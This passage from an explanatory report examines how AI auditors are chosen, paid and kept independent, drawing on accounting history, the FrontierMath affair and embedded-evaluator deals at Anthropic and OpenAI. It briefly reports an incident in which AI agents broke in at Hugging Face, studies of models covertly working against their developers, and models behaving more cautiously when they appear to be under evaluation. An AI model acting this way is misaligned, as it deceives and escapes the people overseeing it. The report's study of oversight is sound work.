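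In the first experiment, auditors gave a good report 74% of the time if the firm had chosen and paid them, 60% if it had only paid them, and 64% if it had done neither. A second experiment found a smaller gap, which was statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the participants. The main difference was in how auditors treated firms when the evidence pointed to bad practices. In the second experiment, they still gave these firms a good report 42% of the time if the firm had chosen them, and about 20% of the time otherwise.

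Firms sought lenient auditors. The firm with first choice got the most lenient auditors 65% of the time, and stricter ones only 34% to 42% of the time.

The chosen auditors gave good reports to firms they believed were probably bad, even though they thought no better of the firms than the other auditors did. The effect was strongest among those who said they felt obliged to the firm. This differs from the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found, and suggests that gratitude may matter as well.

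Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that taking away the firm's choice of auditor might be enough. The factory audits that Short and colleagues studied suggest otherwise, since payment seemed to matter even when the supplier had little say in who did the audit. The laboratory experiment may understate the influence of a large client, because the fees were tiny and paying gave the firm no say over the auditor's later work. It also did not include firms that chose an auditor without paying.

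Other experiments took the choice of auditor away from managers. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up laboratory markets and found that auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors could hire and fire them than when managers could. Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, had an independent third party hire auditors at random and told the auditors that they were working for the investors. Audit quality rose, and it rose further when the third party considered auditors' past accuracy. This suggests that random hiring is better than letting managers choose, but is not the best method available.

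### Other ways to choose and pay an AI auditor

At the start of 2026, donors and developers funded most organisations that assess AI. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They don't yet recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well these options work.

The table compares the main options, using Larkfield as the company under audit. In the model, *F* is the auditor's yearly profit from the audit, and *L* is the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false report.

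| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified auditors | Larkfield or a fund | *p* falls to almost zero |
| Compulsory rotation | Larkfield | Larkfield | *F* lasts only until the auditor must leave |
| Contract that Larkfield can't cancel | Larkfield | Larkfield | *p* is zero until the contract ends |
| Pooled fund | Larkfield, unless the fund assigns auditors | The fund | *F* comes from the fund, but may still depend on Larkfield's choice |
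| Industry levy | Whoever runs the levy | All developers | *F* depends much less on any one developer |
| Public appointment | A government agency | Taxpayers, developers or both | *p* depends on the agency |
| Insurer, investors or customers | Whoever pays | The insurer, investors or customers | *L* includes their future business |
| Philanthropy | Donors, but Larkfield grants access | Donors | *F* comes from donors |

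Random assignment most directly addresses opinion shopping, but it works less well when the pool of auditors is small. If only three firms can do the work, one of them, Pell, can expect to be assigned to Larkfield about every third year and may want to stay on good terms with the company. Larkfield could also try to influence which firms enter the pool.

Rotation appears to have a large effect in the model. If Pell had to leave Larkfield after two more years, the relationship in the earlier example would be worth about $3.5 million instead of $20 million, and the loss needed to keep Pell honest would fall from $200 million to about $35 million.

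But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row before the experiment, and false reports were still widespread. The model leaves out the other factories: an auditor that has to leave one client still wants new ones, and a reputation for leniency helps to attract them. Rotation may not make auditors look much more independent either. In one experiment in *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors saw no significant difference in independence between replacing the whole audit firm every five years and replacing only the partner in charge. They put more trust in auditors under a strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees the audit.

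A contract that Larkfield can't cancel protects Pell only while it lasts. If Pell finds the defect with four years left, the business it could lose afterwards is still worth about $13.7 million today, and the required loss falls only to about $137 million. A ban on renewal would remove that pressure. Larkfield could also pay the whole fee to a neutral party at the start, so it couldn't delay payment after bad news. But it would still choose the auditor, and could sign a long contract with the most lenient one.

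A pooled fund has the same weakness if Larkfield can choose the auditor, so the fund needs to assign the auditor as well as pay them.

A small industry levy could fill such a fund. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.04% would pay for ten audits at $4 million each. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of auditors. But developers might then pressure whoever runs the fund instead of the auditor. If one developer contributes half the money and can withdraw, the administrator has a reason to avoid auditors that developer dislikes. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed in advance would be safer, and an industry body that ran it would need protection from its largest members.

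Public appointment takes the choice of auditor away from the industry. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise and paying them with a mix of public money and industry fees. But the appointing agency can have its own reasons to want a favorable report, for instance if the government uses Larkfield's models or hopes to attract AI companies. Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal told Mongabay India that the agency overseeing India's new auditors could give in to pressure from industry or government if it is not independent. A lottery would leave officials less discretion over any single appointment.

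Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they pay for accidents, and Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention. An auditor that missed a defect could lose the insurer's business, which would give it a reason to be honest. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only up to its policy limit. If that limit is $500 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that wanted Larkfield's premiums might choose a less demanding auditor.

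Investors have less reason to care about AI accidents than the experiments by Mayhew and Pike might suggest. False financial accounts mislead investors themselves, but a dangerous model may mainly harm other people, and an unfavorable audit could lower the value of the investors' shares. Business customers, such as hospitals and banks, would want to know whether a model works safely for them. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use it to make a weapon, and each would prefer that another customer paid.

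### Donors have interests too

Philanthropic funding has the advantage that an evaluator can examine Larkfield without taking a fee from it. But grants come up for renewal, so the incentive model still applies, with the donor in place of the client. A donor who has invested in AI companies may prefer reassuring findings. An evaluator that depends on a donor who has spent years warning about AI could be tempted to exaggerate a defect, because that donor may prefer alarming findings.

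Donors' interests are usually less direct than Larkfield's. A single audit can delay a product that Larkfield has spent heavily on, while few donors gain or lose much from one conclusion. Evaluators can reduce the problem further by publishing their donors' names, taking money from people who disagree about AI, and asking for long grants that do not depend on results. Donors should not see drafts before publication.

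The larger limitation is that a grant does not give an evaluator access to the company. If Larkfield can refuse access to its next model, a donor-funded evaluator still has a reason to keep Larkfield happy. Donors can also lose interest, which makes philanthropy an unreliable way to fund audits required every year.

### Are there enough competent auditors?

One objection to assigning auditors is that Larkfield may be better than an official at judging who is competent to examine its models. AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mainly looks for deception by AI systems, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A lottery that assigned SecureBio to test for deception would waste time.

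The lottery could be limited to auditors qualified for the particular risk, but the pool would be smaller and someone would have some discretion over who gets into it. In Gujarat, the regulator certified the firms before the researchers assigned them. Firms that had produced poor reports when factories hired them produced much better ones under the new system, so lack of skill was evidently not the main problem there. It may be a bigger problem in AI, where some measurements have no agreed method.

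Rewarding accuracy would also help, as Mayhew and colleagues found, but someone has to know the right answer. Engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, and a second team could check an AI audit by repeating a random sample of Pell's attacks on the same version of the model. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. An overseer could plant a known weakness in a test model and record which auditors find it, although an auditor that finds planted weaknesses may still miss real ones.

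Assigned auditors may also be slower, because each new one has to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where this takes a lot of time. The auditor may become more lenient as it gets to know the company, but it could not win an extension by pleasing its client. Assigning auditors well before a model is ready would also save time. Larkfield's three-week deadline would be less of a problem for an auditor that had already spent six months learning the company's systems.

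The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They thought there were enough potential auditors to make less demanding audits widespread, but not enough to give every frontier developer the most rigorous kind. Independent selection does not cause this shortage, and fair pay may ease it. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use, probably because it paid better than the market.

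Governments could instead employ the auditors. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies do more of the work when the possible harm is great, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In aviation, for example, officials help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it, while private auditors handle most of the work on radio devices. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could do more of the routine work under public oversight. However, the study did not measure which division of work produces better audits.

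They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but that its American counterpart has far less. Such posts can also be hard to fill. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, which is one reason the government turned to private auditors.

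## Consulting work, shareholdings and job moves between auditors and companies

Even if a lottery assigns Pell to Larkfield and a neutral fund pays the bill, Pell's consulting arm can still sell security work to Larkfield, its lead auditor can own Larkfield shares, and its younger staff can hope for jobs there. Each tie gives someone at Pell a reason to go easy on Larkfield. If Pell helped design the safeguards, it would also be auditing its own work. Desai points out that the White House's accord on AI calls for outside assessments without saying how to handle conflicts of interest.

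### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In the earlier example, if Pell sold consulting to Larkfield in the same proportion, the loss needed to keep Pell honest would rise from $200 million to about $416 million.

Andersen also had to judge its own work. It had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, and it advised on some of the partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep Enron. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected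 to its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's work. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to protect its reputation rather than please Enron. But the partner in charge, David Duncan, had built his career on Enron. It is hard to say how much the consulting mattered, since Andersen already had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

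Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act forbids the auditor of a listed company to sell that company certain services, including bookkeeping, financial software systems, valuations, internal auditing and legal advice. Other work, such as tax advice, needs approval from the company's audit committee. The partner in charge and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to other partners after five years. Under a one-year cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company if the chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

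Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules bar members of the audit team and their immediate families from owning shares in the audited company. Under the same rules, someone who moves from that company to the audit firm can't help audit any period in which they worked for the company.

Auditor independence rules need enforcement. In January 2000 the SEC published a review of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which nearly half of the firm's American partners admitted breaking them at least once. Most of the breaches involved investments.

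### Does consulting make audits worse?

The SEC began requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for consulting in 2001. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson examined the disclosures of about 3,000 companies. Those that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. They also had larger unexplained accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash that normal business doesn't account for.

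*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied companies in financial distress. It found no significant link between the consulting fees a company paid its auditor and the chance that the auditor warned the company might soon fail.

Both findings could be right. If an auditor says nothing and the company goes bankrupt months later, investors will sue, so *q* and *L* are both high. An overstatement of profit by one cent per share may never be discovered. But Frankel and colleagues may have detected something other than lenient auditing, because growing or reorganising companies might both buy more consulting and have unusual accruals. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) adjusted for companies' performance and found little evidence of a problem.

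In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler (2018) set up laboratory markets and assigned some auditors to consult for companies they did not audit. The quality of these auditors' audits fell, even though the company under audit was not paying for the consulting. Perhaps people who spend part of their time pleasing managers carry the habit over into their audits. If so, a ban that covers only consulting for the audited company, like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, is too narrow, and auditors should do no consulting at all.

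### Rotation and job moves

Sarbanes-Oxley made partners rotate but let companies keep the same audit firm, and most of the evidence supports that choice. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before a compulsory handover and in the successor's first year. The outgoing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon read the files.

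Replacing the whole firm loses more knowledge. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found that American companies' accounts were less reliable in an auditor's first two or three years, and no worse after nine years or more. Companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, which could explain this. It is a less likely explanation in Italy, where the law requires a new firm every nine years. Even there, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found lower audit quality in the first three years after a change, in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*

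The evidence on job moves is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accruals at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an executive or director. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such pattern at companies that had hired financial staff from their auditors.

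Every few years, an AI evaluator could likewise replace the person who leads its work on Larkfield and keep the rest of the team. The evaluator would retain most of its knowledge of Larkfield's systems, and Larkfield would not have to switch to one of the few other organisations able to do the work.

### How AI evaluators depend on developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does get free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". If Larkfield gave Pell free use worth $1 million a year, Larkfield could hurt Pell by withdrawing it, just as it could by cancelling a $1 million contract. But the free use might never appear in Pell's revenue.

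The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, allows donations from developers' staff. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. The gifts were unconditional, and the policy forbids editorial control by funders. Still, many of those donors presumably own shares in their employer, and Transluce would struggle to replace more than a third of its income. Transluce itself holds no shares in developers, and it discloses free model credits in any research that uses them.

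Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and charges developers the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. This arrangement makes Apollo's reliance on developers for business easy to see but does not remove it.

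Accenture has much broader ties. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would provide embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be a better way to pay. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it could lose consulting work as well as its contract with Anthropic if a report frightened customers away from Claude. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend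 on it financially or operationally.

An evaluator can also have ties to a rival of the company it evaluates. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions require evaluators to disclose such a stake but don't forbid it. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion of a treatment guideline, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

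Job moves can be harder to spot than shares. According to Bak-Coleman, someone who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR could still answer "No" to the Forum's question about working for the company at the same time. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

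### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024 the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them. According to The Decoder, the previous best was 2.0%.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and it had access to the questions and most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a partner but did not disclose OpenAI's ownership of the problems or its access to the data.

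A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the people who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either. Many had assumed that only Epoch would see their work. By late January 2025, Fortune (2025) had called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start. It also said it was preparing 50 problems whose answers OpenAI would not receive.

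Nobody showed that OpenAI had used the answers to raise o3's score. The 50 problems make this easier to check, because a model trained on the other answers should do worse on them. But the test is crude, since a model that solves about a quarter of the problems could show a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the 50 problems and the other 250 by chance alone. OpenAI would also still see the 50 questions and could have its own mathematicians solve them.

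Epoch continued to work for OpenAI, this time openly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data, along with work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that the gains would give it more to spend if AI becomes more important. These shares could also give it a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts about the industry.

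### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026, as the White House and AI companies discussed outside evaluators, critics objected that some of the likely candidates were too close to both the companies and the effective altruism movement. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and its donors have paid for much of the early work on AI safety.

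*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also reports that an Anthropic employee had left to work for METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, which would generally treat an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit as conflicted.

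In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to how the whole field is funded. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. METR, for instance, has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if BP and Shell had similar links to the groups that judged them.

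Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a more partisan charge. It calls AI evaluators a partisan class posing as neutral experts and compares them to the researchers who once worked on online disinformation. It also says that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, but this has no obvious bearing on whether METR's measurements are right.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge the models. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, has similarly said that to assess companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for those companies.

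These ties, like donors' interests, could lead an evaluator to play down dangers or exaggerate them. The same evaluator could have both biases, and they would not necessarily cancel out.

Disclosure can establish facts such as who paid, who owned shares, and when a spouse accepted a post. Disclosing when talks about the post began would also help. But disclosure can't show whether a friendship changed a finding. Under METR's policy, its own staff have to judge whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less, and Moore and colleagues found that people underestimate their own bias.

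Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if they knew it would be disclosed. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough. An evaluator with a conflict should therefore leave the team if possible, and stay and disclose it only if nobody else can do the work.

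Beliefs about AI need different treatment, because everyone qualified to judge a frontier model holds some, including evaluators who think the dangers are exaggerated. Using teams with mixed views and having a second organisation repeat the tests would probably do more to limit bias than a rule about which movements evaluators may belong to.

### Strict rules and scarce experts

Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules for auditors of frontier AI. People leading an audit should not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should strictly separate consulting from auditing and avoid relying heavily on one client. People should wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction, and public registers should list auditors' affiliations and financial interests. Many of the people proposing these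 rules would have to follow them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, and that Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run policy research at OpenAI.

Some of these rules would be hard to meet at present. In other fields, getting more than 10% or 15% of yearly fees from one client raises doubts about a firm's independence. An auditor with five clients that pay equal fees gets 20% from each, and would need seven to fall below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for frontier AI might have to be higher.

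Cooling-off periods do more harm in AI than in accounting, because knowledge of how developers train their models goes out of date quickly. A former employee who waits two years before auditing may have lost much of the knowledge that made them useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees instead work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. The lead auditor could still become a front for the subcontractor, which is one reason they think lead auditors should sign their findings. A ban on joining a developer after an audit would also make evaluators' jobs less attractive unless somebody paid them during the wait.

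Wider conflict-of-interest rules leave fewer people available to audit. Suppose 30 people can test models for biological risks, and 18 of them used to work at a developer, six at each of three companies. If nobody may audit their own former employer, each developer still has 24 possible auditors. If former employees may not audit any developer, only 12 people are left. Barring people from auditing their former employer is enough to deal with most friendships and old loyalties, but not shares, because someone who still owns part of Anthropic also gains when OpenAI gets a bad report. A ban on shares should therefore cover every frontier developer and give people with shares in private companies time to sell.

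Other safeguards take almost no expertise away from audits. An evaluator who starts talking to Larkfield about a job can leave the team auditing Larkfield the same day and work on another company's model. A firm that audits Larkfield can turn down its consulting work and lose only the income, though a small firm with few clients may find this the hardest rule to accept.

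## Control over scope, access and publication

An AI company can steer an audit even if the auditor takes no fee from it, sells it no consulting, employs nobody with friends there, and believes everything it writes. The company can ask a narrow question or withhold evidence that would complicate the answer. The contract may also let it stop readers from seeing the result.

### A narrow question

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. Some versions analysed applicants' faces, and in 2019 a privacy group complained about this to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue later hired ORCAA, an auditing firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis and that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

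ORCAA had examined only one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected, in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), that it didn't cover the assessments people had criticised, including those with facial analysis. ORCAA may have been right about the use it examined, but HireVue wrote the announcement, and someone who saw only that could easily have thought the audit covered the criticised assessments too. An auditor could guard against this by reserving the right to correct a client's public statements about the audit.

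Frontier developers also influence what an audit examines when they write the claims that auditors check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that these claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover every important question about losing control of AI. An auditor who only verifies claims will miss any danger the company hasn't mentioned. Cotra, who works for METR, wants outsiders to form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and then look for evidence. Brundage and colleagues would likewise let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

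### Late and partial access

A short test tends to be reassuring even if the tester is impartial. If one attack in a thousand gets past Larkfield's safeguards and Pell has time for 400 attempts, Pell has only a 33% chance of seeing at least one success. With 4,000 attempts, it would have a 98% chance.

In 2025 METR complained that it had little time to examine OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought the models could probably score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out their abilities. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. Both accounts can be true, since evaluators can be given the right models without enough time to test them.

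Testing a model just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers do. The danger during that time depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning the model.

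Access to documents alone is of little use to an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done. He says auditors mainly need access to people. For example, an engineer can tell an auditor in a minute which of 5,000 logs is worth reading.

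An evaluator who works inside the company and uses a company account may see better behaviour than a customer would. Transluce found in August 2026 that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

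AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reports on one system. Pell could report that 12 of its 400 attacks succeeded, but it would have to rely on Larkfield's assurance that customers get the model it tested, and it would know little about what Larkfield runs in-house.

At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Pell might compare training records with what staff say in interviews, and find out how Larkfield decided the model was ready. But Pell would still have to assume that Larkfield hadn't forged the records or hidden an entire project.

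AAL-3 leaves fewer assumptions untested and covers more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to change the conclusion. To do that, Pell would need evidence that Larkfield could not have faked, perhaps including records of what its computers had been running. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet, so even in the best available audit, the auditor has to assume that the company isn't lying on a large scale. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

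An assurance level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the safety of the model, so an AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that Larkfield is careless. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, for instance after a major update.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access."

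In October, Anthropic began hosting six people from METR. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

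OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

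The table compares the three OpenAI arrangements that most resemble audits with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like, for six people | None, under METR's policy | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Apollo normally charges the market rate | OpenAI may request redactions and delays, and must confirm what staff say |
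| OpenAI and METR | Versions of the model and records from one training run | None, under METR's policy | OpenAI may request redactions and delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI may request redactions and delays, and forbids results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction matters most because the public has no other way to learn about those models. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also send its full findings to the Safety and Security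 Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the pilot's unusual terms on interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

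NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with bad news might reasonably keep quiet under this rule, particularly after the firings at OpenAI that *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes as a warning about self-policing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

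Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may well be useful, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

After the two chief executives' promises and before the agreements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run evaluation organisations and could gain work from embedding evaluators. The letter sets five conditions.

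Evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate. The company should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it embeds evaluators at Anthropic and is also a very large Anthropic customer.

Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. OpenAI has partly done this by choosing four assessors. But each assessor has its own subject, so they may rarely examine the same evidence. Readers would then learn little about how much a conclusion depends on which assessor reached it.

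Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, and to speak freely to the company's board. The company should be able to redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI have broader rights that extend to non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information".

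Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator should be confident that it will not lose funding over them. Evaluators should also have the same access as the company's highly privileged staff, except to customers' data. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to this, and OpenAI's pilots fall well short.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as one example of suitable terms, and lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the standard's early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare contracts, and a developer would find it harder to hide that its terms were harsher than its rivals'. But AEF-1 can't make a company agree to better terms, and the Forum admits that far more work is necessary.

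### The same finding under two contracts

Pell gets past Larkfield's safeguards in 12 attacks and considers this a serious weakness in them. It sends Larkfield a draft on 1 March, and Larkfield plans to release the model on 1 April.

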